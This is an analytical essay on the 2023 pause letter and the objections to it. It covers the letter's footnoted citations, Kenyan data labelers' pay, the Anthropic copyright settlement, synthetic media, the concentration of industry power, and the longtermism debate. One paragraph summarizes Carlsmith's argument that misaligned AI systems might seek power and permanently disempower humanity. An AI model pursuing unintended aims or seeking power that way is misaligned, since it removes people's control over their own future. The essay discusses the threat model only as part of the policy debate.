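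Dori-Hacohen could therefore accept the opening sentence, since it doesn't rule out danger from weaker systems. She objected to its condition that the AI have human-competitive intelligence. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters. A reader who sees her paper in the footnote will probably wrongly conclude that she thinks either that current AI has human-competitive intelligence or that the danger begins at that level. She also complained that important risks which don't threaten humanity's existence don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention". That is a criticism of public debate more than of the citation, because her cited paper is about existential risk.

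The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have used her argument. In its FAQs, FLI answered readers who thought AGI was hype by pointing to a drug-discovery model that researchers had used in 2022 to generate possible biochemical weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the same research when they discuss engineered pandemics. The model could be useful to a poisoner even though its intelligence isn't human-competitive.

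### The DeepMind survey

A third work also fits the sentence badly, but none of the objectors wrote it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), by a team at DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversation with chatbots, and damage to jobs, equality and the environment. The team marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Stereotyping is an observed risk, and one example is a finding that GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Help with writing malware was still an anticipated risk when the team finished the work in summer 2021.

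Like the parrots paper, which it cites, "Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" warns that people may trust a chatbot too much if it seems human, and may hold it responsible for what its developers did. It also supports FLI a little by arguing that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it and the remaining errors will do more damage. If so, greater ability can increase a risk without any change in the system's goals or in whether it understands.

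The survey by Weidinger and colleagues is an odd choice for the footnote, however, because of what it leaves out. They exclude risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and refer readers to other literature for some of these. They also exclude risks from superintelligence "as described in (Bostrom, 2014)". The same footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in support of the same sentence. Weidinger and colleagues don't say that he is wrong, but they chose to study something else, so their survey can't count as research on the kind of AI he describes.

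The capabilities that the 2021 survey treated as distant may have been closer by March 2023, but that would only make the survey a weaker guide to GPT-4.

### The works that do support it

The footnote does include works on the danger the drafters had in mind. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, lays out the argument premise by premise and gives each premise a probability. His argument begins with AI that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion (table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, 2023). Some of these systems would have aims that people did not intend, and would seek power to achieve them. If this happened on a large enough scale, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, which Carlsmith counts as an existential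 catastrophe. He tries to avoid relying heavily on a very sudden leap in AI capabilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world.

Carlsmith's argument is plainly about human-competitive intelligence and profound risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe his systems as having no specific level of general intelligence, but the argument still matches the letter's claim, because a machine could beat the best strategists and scientists while being poor at many things people do easily.

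Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen group Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* with the books by Bostrom and Brian Christian, as work on how to ensure that advanced AI systems have values in line with ours. Russell was closer to the letter than the cited authors who signed nothing or objected, since the Future of Life Institute named him and Yoshua Bengio as experts its staff had consulted while writing it.

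The word "shown" does not fit these works well. Carlsmith offers reasons and probabilities about machines that did not yet exist, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen remark that much of the literature on aligning AI starts from capabilities that are still hypothetical. One can find Carlsmith's reasoning persuasive and still think that "argued" would have been the honest verb. The parrots paper and the DeepMind survey document plenty of observed harm, but from systems that were not claimed to have the human-competitive intelligence the letter described. The drafters cited both kinds of work in one note, which made a forecast look like a finding.

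### Tegmark's and Hendrycks's replies

Tegmark responded to the criticism by telling Reuters that citing an author only claims their support for one sentence, and doesn't commit the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to everything the author thinks. He was right that citing someone doesn't imply that they support the whole letter. But his standard for a citation was stricter than necessary. Scholars often cite a paper for its data while rejecting its conclusions, without claiming that its author would agree with them. "Stochastic Parrots" does contain evidence of serious risk, and Tegmark could have said so. Instead, he said that its authors endorsed a sentence that two of them had already publicly attacked. By his own rule, FLI should have removed the citation or changed the sentence. FLI's 5 May version of the letter, produced more than a month later, still had the citation and the original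 sentence.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited in the footnote, and he stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which look unlikely but would be devastating. Dori-Hacohen would have little reason to disagree, since her paper with Bucknall opens with the same case for studying existential risk. That is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but it has no bearing on whether the drafters described her work correctly.

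### How serious was the misrepresentation?

The case against the footnote is strongest for the parrots paper, whose authors reject the description of AI on which the sentence depends. It is weaker for Dori-Hacohen's paper, which is compatible with the sentence but was written to argue against tying existential risk so closely to human-level AI. The DeepMind survey supports the claim of serious risk but does not cover the systems the sentence describes. Carlsmith's and Russell's works are appropriate citations, though they offer arguments more than proof.

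The drafters could have solved most of this by leaving out "with human-competitive intelligence" and writing only that AI systems can pose profound risks, a claim all these works would have supported reasonably well. But the edit would have made it harder to justify asking laboratories to stop at the level of GPT-4, because a reader who learned that much weaker systems were already dangerous might have asked why the line should be there.

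The letter's footnote hid a disagreement that the Future of Life Institute knew about. It listed twelve titles in alphabetical order to support a sentence about "extensive research", with no sign that researchers disagreed. Yet in FAQs published within days of the letter, the institute called AGI "a polarizing issue even for scientists who work on AI every day". Two footnotes would have been enough to separate work on harms from existing systems from work on what more capable ones might do.

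There is no sign that the drafters meant to deceive anyone. They may have wanted to acknowledge research on bias and misinformation alongside the work on existential risk, and leaving it out would have given the researchers a different reason to complain. They also gave full titles, so readers could check the sentence against the papers. But few people check the references of an open letter, and citing a famous paper by well-known critics of the industry gives a claim more authority.

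It is less clear whether citing these researchers made them look like supporters. Nobody at FLI said that the researchers had signed. But Reuters used the verb "disown" in its headline, which makes sense only if people might otherwise have thought the campaign was partly theirs. One author's views also cannot settle what a jointly written paper endorses. Zachary Kenton, a co-author of the DeepMind survey, signed the letter, as did José Hernández-Orallo, whom Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had thanked for his comments on their paper.

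## Did the letter ignore harms already happening?

The counter-statement published by DAIR says that the pause letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems". It lists worker exploitation and "massive data theft", an "explosion of synthetic media", and the concentration of power in a few hands. Taken literally, the charge is false, because two sentences earlier the counter-statement approves of the letter's call for watermarking, which is a remedy for synthetic media.

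The critics had a better case than the letter's references to existing harms suggest. The letter's drafters mentioned synthetic media and the power of technology leaders, but proposed a specific remedy only for synthetic media. They didn't mention the people who label data or those whose work companies train on. They also put a pause in training ahead of everything else, though a pause would have left all of these harms roughly where they were.

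### The people who read the worst text

The best evidence on labor came from a Time investigation published ten weeks before the counter-statement. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how OpenAI had made ChatGPT less toxic. Its predecessor, GPT-3, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI instead trained a second program to detect such material, using passages that people had labeled as violence, hate speech or sexual abuse. It built this detector into ChatGPT to block toxic output before users saw it, and could also use it to clean the training data of later models.

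The labels came from Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. From November 2021, OpenAI sent it tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers, in three teams, read the passages in nine-hour shifts. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit.

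Sama disputed much of this:

| Question | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, and two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed a Time exposé of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories |

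The evidence on pay is strong, since Perrigo saw payslips among hundreds of pages of internal documents. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama's own lowest figure for pay is below that, although it is probably an after-tax figure, while the minimum is before tax.

The evidence on psychological injury is thinner. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four anonymous accounts can't show how common such injuries were among three dozen workers. But Sama's managers evidently thought the material was dangerous, because they told staff they didn't want to expose them to it any longer. After the cancellation, most workers moved to jobs without the bonus and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling the managers that the work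 was a way to provide for their families. These losses are a reason to provide better pay and care, and they show that canceling a contract to protect workers can also hurt them.

The letter's drafters ignored all of this. They had been reading Perrigo, since they cited an article he published only six days before the investigation. Their one question about work, whether to automate away all the jobs, concerns people AI might replace, not people the industry already employs to make AI usable.

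This omission is awkward because the labelers were doing safety work. The drafters wanted laboratories to concentrate on making existing systems "safe" and "trustworthy", and OpenAI had done that by having people read descriptions of rape and torture. If every laboratory had followed the letter's advice with the same methods, demand for such work would probably have risen. The drafters could easily have added rules on pay, exposure and counseling to their call for safety protocols.

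### Lawsuits and organizing since 2023

Most of the later court action is about Sama's work for Facebook, where moderators in Nairobi screened posts and videos from across Africa. These cases are only indirect evidence about language models, but the contractor was the same and the material was at least as disturbing. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, brought the first case in 2022. He alleged poor conditions and irregular pay, and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. They said that the work had damaged their mental health and that Majorel, the firm that took over the Facebook contract, had refused to consider them for jobs, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports.

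Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did no business there and hadn't employed the moderators directly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The ruling matters to anyone who labels data through a contractor, since OpenAI had likewise told Time that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

The moderators have had less success in getting a decision on the facts. allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that a judge postponed a ruling due on 12 February 2026. Despite its title, allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* describes only an order for a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The case was back before the Nairobi labor court on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour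 dispute to court* (2026) lists still unproven allegations, including forced labor, human trafficking and the intentional infliction of mental harm. Sama has said in its defense that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, and they may struggle to get any of it from Sama. The Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported that the firm gave notice of 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that by November Sama was liquidating, and that it blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. If a contractor can close before a court decides what it owes, the workers' main hope of compensation is the company that hired it.

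Workers have also organized. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's earlier reporting on Facebook with prompting a lawsuit and a successful vote to form a union. Kenya now has a Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then worked a second job as the hidden human behind AI "sex bots". He told Koebler (2026) in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that he and other labelers developed insomnia and PTSD. Many people in the trade earn a few dollars a day, and the association wants better pay and mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

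Such agreements and the fear of losing work are two reasons outsiders know so little about how common these injuries are. Ankers Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* summarizes 2025 research by Equidem, a labor rights group, which found that platforms ban workers and that the threat of a ban keeps others from complaining. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Perrigo's investigation, in which all four workers insisted on anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods.

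The objectors were right about labor in March 2023, and evidence since then has further supported them. But nobody has yet reliably measured the rate of injury among people who label text for language models, as opposed to those who moderate social media.

### Is it theft to train on other people's work?

The counter-statement lists data and labor in the same item, presumably because companies take both to build a model. By 2023 it was publicly known that laboratories had scraped the internet, but much less clear whether this amounted to theft. Perrigo's investigation ends with a remark by the AI ethicist Andrew Strait that much of the scraped data was "unattributed and used without consent".

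In law, theft usually means depriving the owner of something. A company that copies a novel leaves the novelist with her book and her rights in it, so the legal question is whether the company infringed her copyright. American law allows some copying without permission, under "fair use". Judges ask, among other things, whether the new use is "transformative", meaning that it makes something substantially different from the work.

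The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors tested this in court in 2024, when they sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He ruled that it was also fair use for Anthropic to buy millions of printed books, strip off the bindings and scan the pages. But Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate sites and kept more than seven million of them in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Alsup found that this violated the authors' rights.

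Anthropic then faced a December 2025 trial over what it owed, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. It settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright recovery in American history, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. That is about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had claimed their share for 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own.

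Both sides have overstated the outcome. Bartz called it a step toward accountability for "Big AI's breathtaking theft", but "theft" suits the pirated downloads much better than the training. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that training on books is fair use and that this "remains the law today", but one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In the L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), the legal scholar James Rubinowitz dismissed the fight over whether training is fair use as "yesterday's war", which seems premature because dozens of similar suits are still going on and the settlement doesn't decide them.

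The objectors' charge of "theft" was a poor legal description of a complaint that was mostly about consent and money. Alsup's ruling counts against the claim that training on people's work without permission is itself illegal, at least for books in the United States. The case does support the claim that companies took the work without asking or paying and built valuable products from it. The ruling may make this practice legally safer, since a company that follows Alsup's reasoning can buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it without asking the author.

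The pause letter doesn't mention where laboratories got their data or whether anyone had agreed to its use, even though its signatories included Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, which licenses photographs. The omission is odder in *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's policy brief of April 2023, because there the institute did worry about theft. It noted that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March and asked governments to require watermarks in AI models so that developers could pursue anyone who distributed them illegitimately, but it proposed no equivalent protection for the people whose writing went into the models.

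### How much synthetic media, and how much harm?

The counter-statement claims that synthetic media "reproduces systems of oppression" and endangers the information people rely on. The claim about oppression had good support by March 2023, because researchers can measure a model's bias by giving it many prompts and counting the biased responses. The DeepMind survey had reported how often GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, and FLI's April brief cites similar research.

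Showing an "explosion" would require estimates of how much of what people read, see and hear comes from a machine, how much of that is misleading, and how many people it misleads. Neither the objectors nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered any. The April brief cites a newspaper story about criminals who used AI-generated voices to pose as victims' relatives, and another in which disinformation researchers warned about chatbots. In its FAQs, FLI mentions a man's suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot. These were serious cases, but none shows how often such things happen, and a suicide may have several causes.

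Synthetic media is also hard to count. A researcher who can't distinguish synthetic text from human writing will miss the most convincing examples. If she counts only the fakes that someone has exposed, the total may rise just because people are looking harder. Watermarks would make counting easier and protect readers, but only if they survived editing. The objectors therefore had strong evidence of bias in what the models produced, but much weaker evidence of how fast synthetic media was spreading or how much damage it was doing.

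The letter's answer to its critics is also strongest here. The letter called for provenance and watermarking systems, and in its April brief FLI also asked for standards that would let a reasonable person work out whether online content was synthetic or altered. FLI wanted governments to write into binding law a UNESCO agreement that recognizes people's right to know when they are dealing with a machine. The brief also covered a subtler kind of deception, in which a chatbot recommends a certain airline or a more profitable drug because its developer gains from the sale. FLI wanted companies at least to disclose such conflicts of interest, and preferably to have a duty to put the user's interests first.

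These are real remedies for present harms. The objectors could still complain that the drafters asked "Should we let machines flood our information channels" as if the decision lay ahead. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves would also miss some deception. In his second job, Asia sexted with lonely strangers, switching between invented men and women as an algorithm directed him. Such a law wouldn't tell those strangers who was writing to them.

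### Power in a few hands

The objectors and FLI agreed more than either acknowledged about the facts of concentration in the AI industry. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI was in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion, and that Microsoft might invest $10 billion. According to FLI's April brief, training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips running for months and would probably stay "prohibitively expensive to all but the best-resourced players". The day after the letter came out, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, drew the political conclusion that without intervention a "handful of companies" would decide where AI went. AI Now's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* (2023) excerpts her remarks.

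High costs show that few organizations can enter the race. The funding of the newer laboratories is better evidence of how power is divided among those that enter. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which makes the market look more open, but its backers include Amazon and Alphabet. If a new laboratory needs money from one of the largest technology companies to compete, its arrival spreads power less widely than the number of laboratories suggests.

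Evidence from 2026 on labor and copyright is also relevant. When Meta ended one contract, Sama gave notice to more than a thousand people, so a single customer's decision could determine whether a workforce in Nairobi kept its jobs. The Anthropic case may also favor rich companies over poor ones. Few universities or small firms could afford to buy millions of books for training data, the route Alsup found lawful, or to pay the $1.5 billion that the unlawful route cost Anthropic.

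This evidence doesn't measure market share, and it can't confirm the counter-statement's claim that concentration has made social inequality worse. But one comparison gives an idea of the gap between the top and bottom of the supply chain. OpenAI put the total value of its dealings with Sama at about $150,000, and the valuation it was discussing with investors was nearly 200,000 times as large.

The letter plainly objects to private power in its phrase about "unelected tech leaders", but it proposes nothing to reduce that power. The regulators, audits and liability it calls for would limit what a dominant company may do with its systems. They wouldn't create competitors, restrict mergers or give the public its own computing power.

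The pause might have helped OpenAI's rivals catch up a little, since they could have trained models up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI had to stop there. FLI didn't expect much catching up. In its FAQs, it answered the worry that other countries would overtake the leaders by saying that six months wasn't long enough for others to "catch-up". A later proposal, in the April brief, could even have helped the leaders by making access to large amounts of computing power depend on a comprehensive risk assessment, including checks on customers and a plan to reduce the risks. There are good safety reasons for that, but a company with a large legal department would find it easier to comply than a new one. A high computing threshold could exempt small developers, but not a newcomer trying to match the largest models.

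### What FLI did about the complaint

FLI quickly answered the charge in its FAQs, dated 31 March 2023. It replied "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter means that FLI isn't concerned about present harms. It said that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to labor, weaponization and environmental degradation. FLI called these "deeply concerning" and denied that work on them excluded work on more advanced AI. FLI describes the page as a live document, so some of the wording may be later than the date.

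That list covers more than the letter did, including much of what the counter-statement listed. FLI also said it had already supported the European Union's AI Act and proposed liability directive, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. The FTC action is close to what the objectors wanted done about AI hype. This record suggests that FLI was concerned about present harms before its critics complained.

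*Policymaking in the Pause*, published twelve days later, is a better test, because a policy paper has room for remedies that an open letter might leave out. It did well on discrimination. FLI wanted compulsory outside audits for any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, whatever its size, and gave the example of credit scoring that works against certain ethnic groups. Developers would need a certificate before releasing such a system. New national agencies would be able to demand assessments of a system's effects and act on them, and would keep records of failures, such as an innocent person's arrest after a facial recognition error. FLI had supported the NIST framework but criticized it for being voluntary and for letting organizations "accept" risks that they imposed on society. Most of these proposals could have come from an AI ethics researcher, and they apply to systems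 far weaker than GPT-4.

The brief did much worse on labor and concentration. The FAQs describe both as harms that AI systems cause now, while the brief describes them as things that "could" happen when the systems become more sophisticated. None of its seven recommendations is aimed at either.

FLI's brief was longer than the letter and came two weeks later, but it also dropped one of the letter's own demands. Each contains seven proposals, and most of them match, but the brief has no counterpart to the letter's last item, well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The count stays at seven because FLI split the letter's item on watermarking in two, making leaked models a separate recommendation. The dropped item was the only one in the letter that dealt with people's livelihoods, however vaguely, so the brief offered workers less than the letter had.

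FLI's proposals for research funding show the same priorities. In the brief, FLI criticizes companies for cutting or abolishing their "responsible AI" teams, and treats this as a sign that they gave too little weight to safety and ethics. It asks for more public money for three technical areas: alignment, the reliability of critical systems, and methods for explaining what a model is doing. Explanations might help someone challenge a biased decision, but FLI didn't ask for money to study discrimination, working conditions or the effects of concentrated power, which were among the harms it had just called deeply concerning.

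FLI's later work has continued to address some kinds of present harm. It has campaigned to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on dangerous AI companion apps, to train crisis counselors and create a form for reporting harm. Both projects concern what AI systems do to the people who use them or encounter their output. The labelers in Nairobi and the authors in the Anthropic case complained instead about what companies did to them while building the systems, and neither the letter nor the brief offered a remedy for that.

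## Was the letter an expression of longtermism?

The four researchers who wrote the counter-statement, published by DAIR, attributed the pause letter's omissions to ideology. They call FLI "a longtermist organization" and describe the letter's hypothetical risks as the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which they say ignores the harm AI systems do now. The label fits some of FLI's founders and donors fairly well, but it fits the letter badly, because its argument doesn't depend on people who might live in the far future and the signatories who later explained themselves mostly worried about nearer-term risks.

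### Why the far future might matter most

Longtermists start from a claim that is hard to reject. Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, an article on the dispute, quotes the opening of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill: "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." MacAskill adds that we can make their lives better. Anyone who wants nuclear waste buried safely already agrees with him. He and Hilary Greaves have also defended strong longtermism, the much bolder view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today.

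The bolder view relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. That makes 10 million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, then has an expected benefit of 10<sup>16</sup> divided by 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives. By this reasoning, it does a hundred times as much good as a charity certain to save a million people alive today.

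The philosopher Nick Bostrom used these round numbers in a 2013 paper. Ten years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, he had imagined far larger populations spread through space. A critical article reposted by Ethical Psychology (2022) quotes his remark that the exact numbers matter less than "the fact that they are huge". Bostrom also estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. A longtermist who thought the pause would reduce the risk at all should therefore have considered a six-month delay well worth it.

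The weak point is the probability, because nobody can measure a change of one chance in 100 million. If the project makes extinction slightly more likely, the enormous number magnifies the mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) calls this false precision, a show of mathematical rigor that hides our ignorance and can still appeal to powerful people. But someone can reject the calculation and still worry about extinction. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the doctrine while accepting that future people matter and that existential risk is important.

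### Torres, Gebru and "TESCREAL"

In her thread, Bender linked to *Against longtermism*, an essay by Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once published a book defending longtermism. Torres calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", and argues that if fulfilling humanity's potential matters more than anything else, people may accept terrible harm to those who actually exist in order to achieve it.

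Torres's earlier essay in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, who told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". In a calculation like Bostrom's, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions but leaves survivors to rebuild counts for very little compared with extinction. This is a real danger of longtermism. But Tallinn's remark is weak evidence that anyone reasons this way, because a person can doubt that climate change will end humanity and still consider it a catastrophe.

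Haydn Belfield, defending longtermism in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism avoid them, especially the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Torres also wrote that it was difficult to overstate how influential longtermism had become. An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center that Bostrom directed, rejects that claim as an exaggeration in a reply titled *Remarks about longtermism*.

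Gebru and Torres then widened the target. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, and their paper on it, *The TESCREAL bundle*, came out in the journal First Monday in 2024. DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out the seven names behind the letters, which stand roughly for these ideas:

| Name | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | Life and intelligence should keep expanding without limit |
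| Singularitarianism | Machines will begin to improve themselves very quickly, and people should bring this about safely |
| Cosmism | Intelligent life should spread through space and merge with its machines |
| Rationalist ideology | People should train themselves to reason better (an online community that has long worried about AI) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
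| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies had made AGI their goal. Their answer, as summarized in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that much of the motivation comes from a set of values with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Its supporters say their beliefs have nothing to do with the first wave's prejudices, but Gebru and Torres argue that those prejudices survived.

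In this account, transhumanism is the main link between eugenics and AI. People who once hoped to breed better humans could hope to engineer them instead, and then to build minds that surpass them. Eugenics and transhumanism have a documented early connection. Globaia, in notes on the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley popularized it, and Huxley later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

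The critics have a weaker case that longtermism shaped the letter itself. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* grants that the concept can help outsiders make sense of unfamiliar conversations, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia similarly cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. The critics therefore need to show that longtermism influenced what FLI's staff wrote, not only that the staff had longtermist friends.

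The theory is also difficult to use against the pause letter, because Gebru and Torres set out to explain why people race to build AGI, and FLI was asking them to stop. Torres's answer, reported in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, was that longtermists had talked up AGI as humanity's savior, billionaires had believed them and companies had started building it, and "then suddenly they're freaking out" about the speed. This describes Musk quite well, since he co-founded OpenAI and later signed the letter, but not the signatories who had never wanted AGI.

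### FLI's aims, founders and money

The Future of Life Institute describes its work as steering transformative technologies "towards benefitting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". A longtermist could share that goal, but so could someone who cares only about people alive today, because a large-scale disaster could kill them too.

In *Open Letter, Closed Minds*, the political scientist Gellers (2023) recounts a public exchange in which Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, responded to Bender's charge by telling her that the institute was not longtermist. Bender then challenged him to reveal FLI's funders and to stop publishing alarmist letters. Neither response settles the matter, since an organization may dislike a label that fits it, and asking who funds the organization doesn't show that the label fits.

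The critics have a better case on the founders. Besides Tallinn, FLI's founders include its president, Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* has a chapter on what life could achieve over the next billion years and beyond. The letter's first footnote cites that book along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A reader who looked up these books would soon find the space settlement and digital people that the counter-statement mocks.

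FLI's funding also suggests a link to longtermism, though less clearly. Musk had shared *Astronomical Waste* on Twitter, according to the article that Ethical Psychology reposted. FLI also received $665 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, more than 100 times the Musk Foundation's gift for 2021. DAIR lists Buterin's gift as a "TESCREAL donation", but the Politico passage it quotes is about the size of the gift and the rising financial power of AI groups, not Buterin's beliefs. FLI's wealth helps explain how a small non-profit could campaign on this scale, but it does much less to explain why the staff chose AI as the danger to campaign about.

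FLI's later public statements are mixed evidence of longtermism. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in asking governments for "long-view leadership on existential threats", which is close to longtermist language. But their letter lists the climate crisis first, including its "ongoing impact", followed by pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. An institute that had taken Tallinn's remark as policy would hardly have put climate change first. In March 2026 FLI published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes a future where machines replace people in more and more roles.

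It is fair to call FLI an organization concerned with existential risk, and to say that some of its leaders and donors are close to longtermism. But for the institute itself to be longtermist, its staff would have to think their work is worth doing only, or mainly, because of the vast number of people who might exist in the future.

### Does the letter need future people?

The letter never counts future lives or compares them with present ones. It comes closest to a cosmic view when it quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that many AI researchers had endorsed, on "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". It also promises humanity "a flourishing future with AI", which it explains as a long "AI summer" in which everyone benefits and society has time to adapt. The drafters plainly expected people alive in 2023 to enjoy that future.

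The counter-statement attributes a more exotic future to FLI, in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonize space and create "trillions of digital people". None of this is in the letter. The letter's "digital minds" are AI systems built by the laboratories, and the drafters ask whether we should risk letting nonhuman minds "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They want to prevent a world full of digital minds, at least one that comes about this way.

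An article in The Conversation nonetheless took the phrase "powerful digital minds" as a sign of longtermism, which it defined as the belief that AI endangers humanity's future by becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence. By that definition the letter is longtermist, but so is anyone who thinks AI could kill us all next year. The definition keeps a prediction about technology and leaves out the moral claim about future generations that makes longtermism controversial. A critic who uses the word this way can't hold the letter responsible for Bostrom's arithmetic.

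If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the imaginary project that cut the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million would save 80 expected lives instead of 100 million. For a risk that small, nearly the whole case for action depends on future people. But a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Anyone who believes the danger is that large has an overwhelming reason to act, even without considering future people.

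People inside the effective altruism movement recognize both possibilities. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response* suggests that AI safety work might be worth its cost "just for saving current lives". The contributor also thinks that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, spends heavily on projects that are arguably among the most effective only if longtermism is true. So longtermism may have motivated funding for a good deal of research on AI risk, even though the letter's argument doesn't require it.

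### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they signed. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered questionnaires to people with less time. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, mostly in April and early May 2023.

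Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They signed anyway because they wanted to give AI companies an excuse for caution, or hoped to get the attention of regulators and the public.

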